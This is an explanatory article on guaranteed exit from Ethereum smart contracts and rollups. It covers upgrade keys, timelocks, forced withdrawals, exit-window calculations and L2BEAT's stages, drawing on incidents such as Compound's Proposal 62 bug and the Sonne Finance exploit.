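# Timelocks, escape hatches and forced withdrawals: guaranteed exit from blockchain systems that halt or change

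## Smart contracts, rollups and what it means to be able to leave

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. Ethereum, the blockchain discussed here, also runs programs, some of which hold other people's money. Anyone who deposits into such a program, or into one of the faster networks that rely on Ethereum, depends on two groups: the people who can change the program and the people who keep the network running. Some systems promise guaranteed exit, which means that users can withdraw their assets without either group's permission, whatever those groups do.

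### Programs that hold money, and the keys that change them

A smart contract is a program with its own address on Ethereum, made up of code and data such as a list of balances. According to *Upgrading smart contracts*, a guide in the Ethereum project's documentation, nobody can change the code at an address after deployment. Users can therefore rely on the rules they read, but developers cannot fix bugs in the deployed code.

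Developers get around this with a proxy, a contract that keeps the address, the funds and the data, along with a pointer to a second contract that contains the logic. Every call to the proxy runs the second contract's code on the proxy's data. To upgrade, an administrator overwrites the pointer. The same address, holding the same funds, then follows different rules, and users who do nothing are subject to them.

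The upgrade key is the authority to overwrite that pointer. According to *Proxy Upgrade Pattern*, part of the documentation for OpenZeppelin's library of contract tools, the holder can be a single account, a multisignature wallet (which acts only when enough of its keyholders sign, say three of five) or a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members vote, usually with tokens. A company can be behind any of these. In practice, they differ in how many people have to agree, or lose their keys, before the money is at risk. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) compares the extremes. If one account holds the upgrade key, its holder can drain a bridge in seconds, while a majority multisignature wallet with a 48-hour delay gives defenders two days to react.

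Attackers stole an administrative key, or insiders misused one, in ten of the 72 bridge attacks between June 2021 and July 2026 that Ahmadvand and colleagues catalogued. Those ten attacks were worth about $176 million. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) lists 14 incidents in which attackers used an upgrade to insert malicious code, most of them after a theft of private keys. A multisignature wallet does not always prevent this, because attackers can compromise several keys, as they did at Radiant, one of the 14. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined the 500 Ethereum contracts with the most ether, Ethereum's currency, and found about 2.5 million ether in those whose event logs show an administrator. That figure probably overstates how much ether is in contracts whose code an administrator can replace, since the search also counted contracts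 that had merely changed owner, and an owner's powers may be narrower.

### Layer 1, Layer 2 and the state root

Ethereum processes only a few dozen transactions per second. A Layer 2 network runs transactions elsewhere and relies on Ethereum, the Layer 1, for settlement. The most common kind is the rollup, which posts its transaction data and the resulting state to Layer 1.

Several parts of a rollup matter to someone who wants to leave. The bridge is the Layer 1 contract that holds users' assets and releases them on withdrawal. The sequencer accepts and orders the rollup's transactions, and the proposer publishes the results on Layer 1. Different parties could run these parts, but *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume et al., 2025) found that the same entity often runs them all. Usually the company that built the rollup runs the sequencer, and a foundation or token-holder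 organisation controls the upgrade keys through a multisignature wallet or a Security Council, a committee with emergency powers.

The proposer publishes a state root, a short commitment to every balance and all contract data at one moment. The root is computed with a hash function, which turns any input into a short number so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. In a rollup with eight accounts, the proposer hashes each account's record, joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the four results and again with the last two. The single number left is the root. If any balance changes, the root changes.

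A user can now show her balance to a contract that stores nothing but the root. She supplies her record and the three neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Writing H for the hash function, the contract computes

H(H(H(H(record), s₁), s₂), s₃)

with each pair in its proper left-right order, and compares the result with the stored root. If they match, her record was in the tree. This is a Merkle proof. It stays short as the rollup grows, because each doubling of the accounts adds only one hash: a tree of about a million accounts needs twenty. Ethereum-style rollups use a variant with a different branching pattern, the Merkle Patricia trie, but the principle is the same.

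A Merkle proof shows that a record is included under a root, but not that the root is correct. A proposer who could publish any root could assign itself everyone's money. The two main types of rollup guard against this in different ways.

An optimistic rollup accepts a proposed root provisionally and leaves time for objections. According to *Optimistic Rollups*, another guide in the Ethereum documentation, this challenge period lasts roughly seven days. A challenger and the party defending the root repeatedly halve the disputed computation until they disagree about a single step. A Layer 1 contract checks that step, and the loser forfeits a deposit. The scheme is safe as long as at least one honest party is watching and can get its objection onto Ethereum in time. Ishmaev and colleagues note that many optimistic rollups accept objections only from an approved list, which makes it harder to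 count on an honest party being able to object.

In a zero-knowledge rollup, the operator has to submit a validity proof, a compact cryptographic proof that correctly executing the transactions turns the old root into the new one. *Zero-knowledge rollups*, from the same documentation, describes how the Layer 1 contract adopts the new root only after checking this proof, so withdrawals need no challenge period. They still need an operator who produces proofs.

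Seven days is a convention that designers can change. The L2 Interop Working Group, an Ethereum discussion group, devoted a call to whether optimistic rollups at an intermediate stage of maturity could safely shorten it. Base, a rollup that the exchange Coinbase incubated, has already shortened it. According to Base's *Bridging and Withdrawals*, an upgrade called Beryl set the window to five days, or one day when two independent kinds of proof, a validity proof and an attestation from a sealed area of a processor, support the same root.

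### One hundred dollars, in and out

Suppose a user moves $100 worth of ether into an optimistic rollup and later withdraws it all by the ordinary route. Base's withdrawal procedure is typical.

| Step | What happens | Whose cooperation she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deposit | She sends the ether to the bridge on Layer 1, and the rollup credits her with the same amount | The sequencer, to process the deposit |
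| 2. Use | She trades or pays on the rollup | The sequencer |
| 3. Initiate | She sends a withdrawal transaction on the rollup, which destroys the 100 dollars there and records her claim | The sequencer |
| 4. Publish | A state root that covers her claim appears on Layer 1 | The proposer |
| 5. Prove | She, or anyone else, submits a Merkle proof of the claim to the bridge | Nobody, if she can get the data |
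| 6. Wait | The challenge period runs | At least one honest challenger, in case the root is false |
| 7. Finalise | She, or anyone else, calls the bridge again and it pays out | Nobody, unless someone has paused or replaced the bridge |

Step 6 takes most of the time. On Base, step 4 usually takes 20 to 60 minutes. If a challenger defeats the root she relied on, she has to prove her claim against another root, and her wait starts again.

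She is most exposed between steps 3 and 4, when the rollup has already destroyed her balance but Layer 1 has no record yet of what the bridge owes her. If the proposer stops then, she can neither spend the money on the rollup nor collect it on Ethereum.

She may be able to skip the wait by selling her claim. A liquidity provider, a trader with funds on Layer 1, can verify the pending withdrawal, pay her immediately for a fee and collect from the bridge later. This is a private trade that no contract obliges anyone to offer. A zero-knowledge rollup removes step 6, but steps 3 and 4 still depend on the operator.

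### Two ways to lose access

*Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain ZK Rollups* (Chaliasos, Firsov and Livshits, 2024) distinguishes a rollup's operators, who process transactions and publish results, from its administrators, who can change the Layer 1 contracts. The distinction is useful even when one company does both jobs, because the roles pose different risks. Administrators can change the rules a user relies on, and operators can stop working or refuse to serve her.

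Two episodes from 2024 illustrate the dangers. After an attacker exploited an application on Linea, a zero-knowledge rollup, Linea's team paused the sequencer and blocked the attacker's addresses. The pause left every other user stuck as well. After a similar exploit on Blast, a rollup then holding over $3 billion, the operators upgraded a Layer 1 contract to reject three addresses. The Blast case combines both dangers, since administrators changed the rules to refuse particular users. Both teams were acting against thieves, but Chaliasos and colleagues object that no safety mechanism protected ordinary users from the same power.

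Stoppages are far more common than hostile upgrades but usually only delay users, whereas a hostile upgrade can take everything in the contract. Ishmaev and colleagues collected 32 incidents on Layer 2 networks from June 2022 to August 2025, of which 19 were sequencer disruptions and six concerned bridges or withdrawals. Hostile upgrades barely appear in that list, but thefts by administrative key elsewhere show that they happen. Ahmadvand and colleagues knew the timing of seven attacks that followed a privileged change, and in four the money was gone within an hour.

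### What a guaranteed exit requires

An exit that works against both dangers has to meet five conditions.

1. Notice. Users have to learn of a change before it takes effect, and early enough to finish leaving under the old rules. A timelock, a contract that makes an approved change wait a fixed minimum time, supplies the delay. In July 2025 Ishmaev and colleagues found that 86 percent of 129 Layer 2 projects could upgrade at once and gave users no window at all.

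2. A route that nobody can refuse. In the table above the user depends on the sequencer at step 3 and on the proposer at step 4, so she needs a way round each. Figueira, Derka and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Rollup Escape Hatch Design*, distinguish the two remedies: forced inclusion gets a transaction past the sequencer, and forced withdrawal, or an escape hatch, releases assets when the proposer fails. In the July 2025 sample 13.2 percent of projects had no remedy for a failed sequencer, and in 50.4 percent the failure of the approved proposers would freeze withdrawals.

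3. Available data. A user cannot build a Merkle proof from the root alone; she, or someone willing to help her, needs the records and hashes beneath it. Rollups that publish their data on Ethereum meet this condition for a while. Many now use blobs, a cheap form of storage that Ethereum's computers may delete after about 18 days, so in a long outage someone must have kept a copy. In 27.1 percent of the projects the necessary data was not on chain in the first place.

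4. An honest Layer 1 contract. The bridge has to verify proofs correctly and pay what it owes. Chaliasos and colleagues spell out what their own safety analysis assumes: a live and secure Ethereum, sound cryptography, contracts free of ordinary bugs, and changes only through a defined upgrade process. If an administrator can replace the bridge at once, the other four conditions protect nobody.

5. Enough time and money. Steps 5 and 7 each cost a Layer 1 fee, which does not shrink with the amount withdrawn. If leaving costs 100 dollars, the user with 100 dollars has no exit in practice, though a fund with a million does. She also needs the skill to use an unfamiliar route, or a tool that someone has built for her.

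Ishmaev and colleagues' percentages give every project equal weight, however much money it holds. They cover a catch-all category of less secure systems as well as true rollups, and they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Even so, a promise of exit fails if any one condition fails, and most of the sample failed the first.

### Keeping everyone in, or letting anyone out

A pause is a function that lets a named party stop some or all of a contract's operations at once. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies such powers by how much they stop, from a whole network down to a single account, and by who can trigger them (a fixed set of keyholders, a delegated committee or a general vote). It describes the tradeoff using two terms from distributed systems: safety, which means that bad events such as thefts do not happen, and liveness,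 which means that good events such as withdrawals eventually do. A pause generally increases safety but reduces liveness.

That tradeoff can be worthwhile. Ahmadvand and colleagues describe a bridge that lets at most $1 million out at first, refills that allowance at $1 million a day and stops completely one hour after an attack begins. The attacker gets about $1.04 million, however much the bridge holds, provided the attacker cannot switch off either control. The challenge period does not offer the same protection, because it is designed to catch false state roots, and a thief who exploits a bug in an application on the rollup leaves a valid root. The bridge treats the stolen balance as the thief's, so the thief can also use an exit that nobody can block.

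Whoever can pause withdrawals can also trap honest users, whether by mistake, under pressure or because someone has stolen the key. A pause during a hostile upgrade would keep users in the system while its rules changed. A guaranteed exit avoids this, but it lets anyone leave. Most designers want some of both, and which one takes precedence depends on who controls the pause, how long it lasts and whether it applies to the exit. Designers of markets in which AI agents trade face the same choice, since an operator could halt every agent at once or leave each owner a way to withdraw their money.

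## Timelocks: the enforced delay before a contract is changed

A timelock requires a contract's administrator to publish the exact change on the blockchain, then wait a minimum time before making it. This gives users the notice they need for a guaranteed exit, as long as somebody reads it in time.

### From schedule to execution

TimelockController, from OpenZeppelin's library, is a widely copied design. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* describes the version for Starknet, a zero-knowledge rollup. This version follows the same steps as the Ethereum one. Suppose the signers of a multisignature wallet that administers a bridge want to upgrade the bridge through a timelock with a minimum delay of 48 hours.

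1. The wallet, acting as proposer, calls the schedule function and supplies the upgrade call. The timelock hashes that call into an identifier and starts a timer, which the proposer can make longer than 48 hours but not shorter. The operation moves from the unset state to waiting.
2. For 48 hours anyone can read the upgrade and nobody can run it. An account with the canceller role can call cancel, which returns the operation to unset. If the wallet schedules it again, the full wait starts again.
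3. When the timer expires, the operation becomes ready. This happens automatically.
4. An executor calls the execute function and supplies the upgrade call once more. The timelock checks that its hash matches a ready operation, then makes the call to the bridge. The operation is now done, and nobody can run it twice.

The hash stops a proposer from scheduling a harmless upgrade and executing a different one, because any change to the operation produces an identifier that nobody has scheduled. A proposer can also specify a predecessor, another operation that must be executed first.

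In this design, a ready operation stays ready until someone executes or cancels it. An approved change could therefore wait for months, and a user who deposited during that time would have no notice period left. Other timelocks set a deadline for execution. In the timelock used by Compound, a lending protocol, an action expires if nobody executes it within 14 days after the delay ends, according to cursedid0l's *Compound V2 Proposal Execution and Timelock*. OpenZeppelin's version for the Sui blockchain has a similar grace window, according to its *Timelock API Reference*.

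The deployer can also open the executor role to everybody. Hyperlane's *Govern with Timelocks*, a guide from a network that passes messages and tokens between blockchains, recommends this because an approved change can then go ahead even if the proposer never comes back online. OpenZeppelin tells developers to be very careful with it, and a May 2024 attack on Sonne Finance, a lending protocol, shows the risk. Sonne used Compound's code, in which an attacker can manipulate the accounting of a new market that holds almost no deposits. The team scheduled separate operations, behind a two-day timelock, to create a market for a token called VELO and to let users borrow against it, and allowed anyone to execute them. According to Halborn's *Explained*, a security firm's analysis of the hack, the attacker created the market, exploited this weakness and took about $20 million. A volunteer saved another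 $6.5 million by adding some VELO to the market. CertiK's *Sonne Finance Incident Analysis* traces the loss to rounding. The attacker inflated the value of a unit of the market's shares, then gave up one unit for assets worth two. If Sonne had combined all the steps and a protective first deposit into one operation, the attacker could not have acted between them.

### Why the timelock has to own the contract

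An upgradeable contract accepts an upgrade only from the address recorded as its owner. If the multisignature wallet remains the owner, it can bypass the timelock by calling the upgrade function directly. The deployers therefore transfer ownership to the timelock, which makes the call only after the wait. In OpenZeppelin's voting system, the timelock carries out proposals, so OpenZeppelin specifies that it must also hold the assets that voters control.

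In Compound, for example, a timelock administers all the protocol's contracts, and the voting contract can only queue, execute and cancel actions in the timelock. When Compound replaced its voting contract, it updated one field in the timelock and did not change the ownership of any other contract.

The timelock also has to control its own delay. According to the contract reference for Synapse, a bridge between blockchains, only the timelock itself can call the function that changes the minimum delay, so the change has to pass through the queue. Otherwise a thief with the wallet's keys could set the delay to zero and upgrade the bridge a moment later. Under this rule, the thief has to schedule the cut to zero and wait 48 hours, but can then schedule and execute a hostile upgrade at once. Users still get 48 hours, but during that time they see only a change to one number. Anyone watching a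 timelock should therefore treat a scheduled cut in the delay as notice of whatever might follow it.

A deployer can undo some of this protection by the way it assigns roles. The administrator role grants and revokes the other three, and the timelock holds it automatically. A second account often holds it too during setup, and OpenZeppelin's *How to manage roles of a TimelockController* recommends promptly renouncing the second account's role. That account could not skip the delay, but it could remove every canceller without notice. Where token holders vote on changes, OpenZeppelin also warns against adding proposers or cancellers besides the voting contract. An extra proposer can spend funds without the required vote, and an extra canceller can block changes that voters approve.

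### Quick to lengthen, slow to shorten

Applying the same delay to every change slows those that reduce risk as much as those that increase it. Morpho's *Timelock* describes a more selective approach. Morpho is a lending protocol whose vaults pool deposits and lend them out in markets that a manager chooses. In the first version of its vaults (V1), one delay covers all protected actions, such as raising the cap on what a vault can put into a market. The owner can lengthen that delay immediately but must wait out the current delay to shorten it. The reasoning is that depositors need warning of a change that reduces their protection, but not of one that gives them more time.

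V2 gives each function its own delay. Morpho gives the example of a vault with a seven-day delay for connecting a new, untested adapter (a contract through which the vault invests), a one-day delay for appointing an allocator, who distributes the money, and no delay for actions the manager considers safe. The manager can shorten a delay only after waiting out its current length. Unlike V1, V2 can also require a wait before a delay is lengthened. One argument for this is that long delays also slow repairs, so a thief who could lengthen them at will might stop the manager from fixing anything.

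A V2 manager can also abdicate a function, which sets its delay to infinity and permanently gives up the power to use it. If the manager abdicates the power to restrict who can use a vault, the vault will stay open to everyone, which is better than any notice period for a depositor worried about that change. However, the default delay in V2 is zero, so a depositor has to check the delay for every function that matters to her, while a V1 vault has a single delay to check.

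Delays in the protocols' own documents mostly run from a day to two weeks:

| System | What has to wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperlane | Changes by a contract's owner | At least 1 day recommended |
| Morpho V1 | All protected changes to a vault | 1 day to 2 weeks after the initial setup |
| Morpho V2 | Each function separately | 0 by default; 1 and 7 days in its examples |
| Compound | Changes that token holders approve | 2 days, after a 2-day review and a 3-day vote |

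These projects chose to have a delay, unlike most of those in Ishmaev and colleagues' sample.

### What the delay buys and where it fails

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had a Security Council whose timelock was set to zero. On 1 April 2026 the platform lost about $280 million (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million*). Changes needed signatures from two of the council's five members, and the security firm BlockSec found that the attacker had tricked two of them into signing hostile transactions in advance. According to the research firm Four Pillars, the attacker gained administrative control as soon as the second approval arrived. The attacker then registered a worthless token as collateral, inflated its price and borrowed valuable assets against it. A one-day delay would have made the transfer of control public before it took effect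 and given the other three signers a chance to block it.

According to Hyperlane, a timelock makes a change visible before it runs, lets watchers decode and review it, lets a canceller veto it, and gives anyone who relies on the contract time to react. They can use that time to leave. When Compound put its contracts behind a timelock, OpenZeppelin (2019) welcomed the move from forced, instant upgrades to ones that users could opt out of.

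Cancelling a harmful operation protects more people than leaving does, because it covers every depositor, including those who never heard of the operation. But this depends on who holds the canceller role, which TimelockController also gives to its initial proposers. If a thief takes control of a multisignature wallet that is both the only proposer and the only canceller, the remaining signers may be too few to cancel. A separate canceller solves that problem, but a thief could also take control of it and block a repair.

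A timelock covers only the functions that developers have put behind it. In the Sui edition, a team that uses the low-level functions must check in each of its own functions that the timelock is the right one, and according to OpenZeppelin, forgetting the check "silently disables the delay". Some exceptions are deliberate. ChainSecurity's *Sky* describes emergency actions that bypass the normal delay of a large lending protocol.

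Users can also miss the notice. A timelock records an event on the blockchain but doesn't alert anyone, so Hyperlane tells teams to monitor every timelock they run for scheduled, executed and cancelled operations. A person with a few hundred dollars in a vault is unlikely to do this and relies on someone else to warn them.

Even an attentive user may not understand a scheduled operation. It consists of calldata, which encodes the name of a function and its arguments. For an upgrade, the important argument is usually the address of the new code. To judge the change, she has to find the source code for that address, confirm that it matches what is deployed, and compare it with the old version.

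The delay may also be shorter than the time it takes to leave. If a withdrawal from an optimistic rollup takes seven days, two days' notice is too short for anyone to get out. Espresso Systems' *SafeExitTimelock* is described as giving users enough time to exit if they disagree with an update, but its code is TimelockController with the same four settings, and nothing in it measures how long an exit takes. Linea's *TimeLock* is likewise described as a contract that will own all upgrades and let users leave first. Either contract gives users enough time only if the deployer sets a delay longer than an exit actually takes.

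### Compound's Proposal 62

Compound's experience in 2021 shows that a serious bug can go unnoticed despite public notice and that a delay can slow the repair. Compound pays its users rewards in its own token, COMP, whose holders vote on changes. In April 2021 it added a two-day review before each vote so that developers could audit new code. With three days of voting and two in the timelock, a change then took at least seven days, according to Boardroom, a company that tracks such votes.

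Proposal 62 was meant to let Compound set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers in each market. Its developer submitted it on 21 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token*, and it took effect on 29 September. Anyone could have read the code during those eight days. Tally, a newsletter about such votes, reported that several community members had vetted the proposal, and it passed by 729,781 votes to none. Loewen's *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes* lists what voters saw on chain as two calls that pointed Compound's main contract to a new address, where the code contained the bug.

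The new code let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported that users had already claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million. Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, the company behind the protocol, said that nobody had the controls to stop the payments and that any change would have to go through the seven-day process. Compound's guardian could pause some functions immediately, but not reward payments. Leshner put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, the amount then in the contract.

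That estimate proved too low because Compound's reserve kept sending new COMP to the faulty contract while the repair was pending. Leshner later put the amount at risk at 490,000 COMP, about $162 million at the time, according to ForkLog. Morris (2021) reported that he also asked users to return what they had received, keeping 10 percent as a reward, and threatened to report the rest to the US tax authority as income.

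A community member submitted the first proposed fix, Proposal 63, within hours. It would have switched off all reward payments, breaking other protocols that collected COMP automatically, including Yearn, an investment service. Lavi, in *COMP-63 & COMP-64*, reported that a committee voting on behalf of one large group of token holders opposed it by three votes to one, with one abstention. The proposal passed, but its author cancelled it on 6 October. Proposal 64, which fixed the bug without breaking those protocols, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty upgrade.

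Compound (2021) published the totals on 14 October. Users had returned 163,000 of the COMP they had wrongly claimed, about 200,000 more were still missing, and 130,000 had never left the contract. Users therefore returned a little under half of the roughly 363,000 COMP that went out. The $162 million in the headlines was the amount at risk. At the same price, the missing COMP was worth about $66 million.

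If 168,000 COMP had gone by the time of the first reports, about 195,000 left afterwards, worth roughly $64 million before any returns. A faster repair could have saved at most that amount from then on. The timelock accounted for only two of the seven days the repair took, so without it Compound would still have needed five. An exit would not have helped anyone, since the loss fell on the protocol's reward funds and not on users' deposits.

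Compound had the same problem in August 2022, when it could not correct a faulty upgrade to its price source for at least seven days. A more recent proposal, listed on Goverland, would let a five-member council change market settings on three Layer 2 networks faster. Three members would have to agree, token holders would have three days to veto, and the timelock would then run for one day. These changes are frequent and limited, so the case for a long wait is weaker than it is for new code.

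### Publishing a repair before it takes effect

Compound's bug was already public when Proposal 64 entered the queue. A team that finds a bug nobody else has noticed faces a harder problem. If it schedules a repair, attackers can compare the new code with the old, find the bug and exploit it before the delay ends. A longer delay gives users more time to examine an upgrade, but it also gives attackers more time to study a repair.

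MakerDAO, the lending protocol behind the dollar-pegged token Dai and now called Sky, launched a new version of its system in 2019 with no enforced delay before changes. Soon afterward, The Block's *MakerDAO proposes new security feature to prevent losing all its collateral* (2019) reported a warning by the developer Micah Zoltu that anyone holding about 52,000 of MakerDAO's voting tokens could pass a proposal transferring all the collateral, then worth $340 million, to themselves. MakerDAO's foundation proposed a 24-hour delay, but voters rejected it.

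Mariano Conti, MakerDAO's head of smart contracts, gave the case for having no delay in The Block's *MakerDAO stakeholders vote down security proposal to address ETH collateral risk* (2020). The engineers thought a bug in the new system was much more likely than a hostile vote, and a 24-hour delay would have postponed any fix by at least a day. A delay would make more sense as the system ran without trouble and a bug became less likely. This argument depends on two probabilities that nobody could measure, and on the losses being comparable, which they might not have been because a hostile vote could have taken everything and bugs vary in the damage they do.

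*Dark Spell Mechanism* (Barnes and St.Louis, 2020) describes how MakerDAO, having planned for a delay, could hide repairs until the delay ended. In MakerDAO, a spell is a contract that makes a one-time change to the protocol. Ethereum lets a developer calculate a contract's address before deploying it, so voters could approve an address that held no code yet. When the delay ended, the team would deploy the code and apply the fix in a single transaction, leaving attackers no time to study it. The address is calculated partly from the code, so it would be hard to swap in different code after the vote.

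The drawback was that voters had to approve a change they could not read. Users could not tell a hidden repair from a hidden theft, so the delay no longer helped them decide whether to leave. Barnes and St.Louis acknowledged that the method required trust in the development team. They limited it to bugs that an attacker could exploit immediately or soon, with serious harm to the system, and they wanted an elected third party to confirm the urgency. According to the text of the rule, no such party was in office, and in that case the rule left the job to the development team. MakerDAO has since retired the procedure.

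Developers on Filecoin, a network that pays providers to store files, faced the same tradeoff in 2026. In May, their upgrade to a contract that verifies stored data removed a function that their storage service contract still called when a customer created a data set. They needed a quick fix, but their upgrade procedure required the signers to announce a specific future block for the change, and the announcement failed when the signers' timing slipped slightly. The developers agreed to replace the fixed block with a delay that runs from the announcement.

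The draft code also added a minimum delay, enforced by the contract, that would grow with the time since the last upgrade. This went beyond what the developers had agreed, so in June they asked users and maintainers whether the contracts should enforce a delay at all. The case for a growing delay resembles Conti's argument, since new code is more likely to need an urgent repair than code that has run for months. But a malicious administrator could send a harmless upgrade through the long delay, then follow it with a hostile one while the delay was still short.

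The developers also considered how users would see later changes to the delay. Lengthening it looks like a sign of maturity, while shortening it looks like a loss of security, even if the original delay was too long. This is a reason to start with a short delay and lengthen it as the code proves reliable, although the earliest users then get the least time to leave.

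## Exit windows: whether the delay is long enough to leave

A timelock sets how long a change must wait before it takes effect. Users can leave in time only if exiting takes less than that delay, and exiting an optimistic rollup can take more than a week.

### Subtracting the time it takes to leave

The exit window is what remains of the upgrade delay after allowing for the exit itself:

exit window = upgrade delay − time needed to exit

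Suppose the administrators of an optimistic rollup announce an upgrade that will take effect in ten days, and the sequencer ignores a user who wants to leave. She can use forced inclusion, which takes a day on this rollup. If she only has to start her withdrawal before the upgrade, she has 10 − 1 = 9 days to decide. But the bridge pays only after a seven-day challenge period, and if the upgrade replaces the bridge during that period, the new code determines whether she gets anything. To collect her money under the old code, she has 10 − 1 − 7 = 2 days to decide.

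How long a user has to start a withdrawal depends on the threat. An upgrade that raises fees will probably leave pending withdrawals alone, so she has nine days. If a thief has taken control of the upgrade key, she has only two days, because the thief will not honour a withdrawal that is still pending.

The table below varies the delays. It leaves out the hour or so before a state root covers her withdrawal and the time she takes to notice the announcement.

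| Upgrade delay | Forced inclusion | Challenge period | Time to start a withdrawal | Time to start one that pays out before the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 day | 7 days | 1 day | None: 6 days short |
| 8 days | 1 day | 7 days | 7 days | None |
| 10 days | 1 day | 7 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| 10 days | 1 day | 5 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| 10 days | 1 day | None (validity proofs) | 9 days | 9 days |
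| 31 days | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 23 days |

A two-day timelock would give users of a zero-knowledge rollup one day to start withdrawing before a hostile upgrade, but it would not help users of an optimistic rollup, where withdrawals take longer than two days. Chaliasos and colleagues apply similar reasoning to dYdX, a trading rollup that three of five keyholders could upgrade. Upgrades had to wait at least 48 hours, so a forced withdrawal would have been useful only if it took effect in less than 48 hours.

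### Which delays L2BEAT subtracts

Most published exit windows come from L2BEAT, an organisation that tracks Layer 2 networks. L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework* rates each network on five risks, including the exit window. A window of at least 30 days is green, one of 7 to 30 days is yellow and anything shorter is red. L2BEAT adds a warning if a Security Council can upgrade the system immediately.

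Since December 2023, L2BEAT has calculated this rating as the upgrade delay "minus the delays needed to exit", but its definition does not list those delays. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* names one, the time a temporary pause takes to expire. If a central party can pause a rollup, the upgrade delay has to allow for that time too. Otherwise the party could announce an upgrade, pause withdrawals and let most of the notice period run out.

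L2BEAT's wording does not settle whether the challenge period is subtracted from the upgrade delay when calculating the exit window. Read literally, the wording implies that it is, because nobody can finish leaving an optimistic rollup through the bridge without waiting out that period. A rollup with a seven-day challenge period and a one-day forced inclusion delay would then need an upgrade delay of 15 days to offer a seven-day window, and 38 days to offer a 30-day one. If L2BEAT counts only the time needed to start a withdrawal, 8 and 31 days are enough. Ishmaev and colleagues describe a 30-day delay as covering several challenge periods, which fits the second reading, since the challenge period then runs inside the 30 days. A user who fears a hostile upgrade should subtract the challenge period from the published window unless she knows it has already been subtracted.

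L2BEAT gives a project an exit window above zero only if users can reliably bypass both a failed sequencer and a failed proposer. A 30-day timelock doesn't protect users if the sequencer can ignore their withdrawal requests for all 30 days.

### The Stages and who is exempt from them

L2BEAT also combines several of these conditions into a single grade. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed the idea in 2022, and L2BEAT turned it into a set of rules the following year. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* has three grades:

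| Stage | Notice that users must get | Who can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None required | Whoever holds the upgrade keys |
| 1 | At least 7 days to exit, for upgrades by anyone outside the Security Council | The Security Council, which must have at least 8 members and a 75 percent threshold |
| 2 | At least 30 days to exit, even if token holders voted for the upgrade | The Security Council, but only to fix a bug that the contracts themselves can detect |

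Stage 0 does require some of what users need to exit. The rollup must publish its state roots and data on Layer 1, provide the software that reconstructs its state, and use a proof system. If that system relies on challenges, at least five outsiders must be able to submit them.

Stage 1 rests on the broader principle that, apart from bugs, compromising at least 75 percent of the Security Council should be the only way to block a withdrawal indefinitely or push through a false one. L2BEAT's *Stages update* uses OP Mainnet, a large optimistic rollup, to show why a council that can intervene is not enough. OP Mainnet had a safeguard that let its foundation switch off open challenges and propose state roots itself. The 13-member council could reverse a false root only if ten members signed. The foundation could therefore have switched to its own proposals, bribed four members to do nothing, published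 a false root and emptied the bridge seven days later. OP Mainnet had to change this design to qualify for Stage 1 under the revised principle.

At Stage 1, the council can still upgrade the system without notice if enough members agree, which means six people on the minimum council of eight. The seven-day window protects users from upgrades made by a company or a token vote, but the council is exempt so that it can repair a bug before anyone exploits it. At Stage 2, the council can act immediately only on evidence the contracts can check, such as two valid proofs that support contradictory results.

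A rollup at a higher stage is not necessarily safer. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), a longer explanation of the same rules, points out that a team could easily deploy a Stage 2 rollup with an experimental proof system or unaudited contracts. The stages measure how much users depend on particular people, and reducing that dependence makes users safer only once the people are a greater risk than the code. Conti made a similar argument at MakerDAO when he opposed a delay for a new system. Both arguments are weakened by the fact that nobody knows how likely either risk is.

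Some developers also object to the order of the stages. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a post on Starknet's forum, proposed moving long exit windows out of Stage 2 and defining that stage by users' ability to get transactions processed. It argued that forced transactions are too slow for many financial applications, where a lender can sell a borrower's collateral within seconds. For a borrower in that position, a sequencer that cannot refuse her transactions matters more than 30 days' notice of an upgrade.

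Few rollups have reached even Stage 1. According to Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest*, L2BEAT reviewed 136 projects in summer 2025 and let 26 keep their Layer 2 status. Eight of those were at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Starknet, Base, Optimism (OP Mainnet), Unichain, Scroll, Ink and Kinto. By spring 2026, L2BEAT listed five optimistic rollups at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain.

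### Why seven days, and why now five

The challenge period is the longest wait in most exits from an optimistic rollup. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* explains that the period gives people time to respond if a majority of Ethereum's validators, the participants who vote on new blocks, start to censor transactions. A faster dispute process would therefore not by itself allow a shorter wait, although developers often assume that the period reflects how long a dispute takes.

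Such a majority cannot forge the signature needed to take ether from an ordinary account, but it can steal from an optimistic rollup's bridge by publishing a false root and censoring every objection until the challenge period ends. The remedy is a fork, in which everyone else moves to a version of Ethereum that excludes the censors. L2BEAT's timeline allows one day to detect the attack, five to agree on, build and activate the fork, and one to carry out the dispute.

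Each side of a dispute has a clock that runs only during its own turn, as in chess. L2BEAT assumes about 70 moves, of which the honest side makes 35. An attacker who controls the validators could run down the honest side's seven-day clock by delaying each of its moves by about five hours, which might be harder to detect than censoring continuously for a week.

The five days allowed for a fork are an assumption. The best precedent is Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, in 2016, which took six days from start to finish (Buterin, 2025, *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows*). That matches the six days L2BEAT allows for detection and the fork together. A reply to L2BEAT's post pointed out that another fork that year, which reversed a large theft, took nearly a month. On a November 2025 L2 Interop Working Group call, one participant said that a fork would be catastrophic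 and made little sense as the reason for a seven-day wait. Another thought that protection against a majority attack would need much more than seven days.

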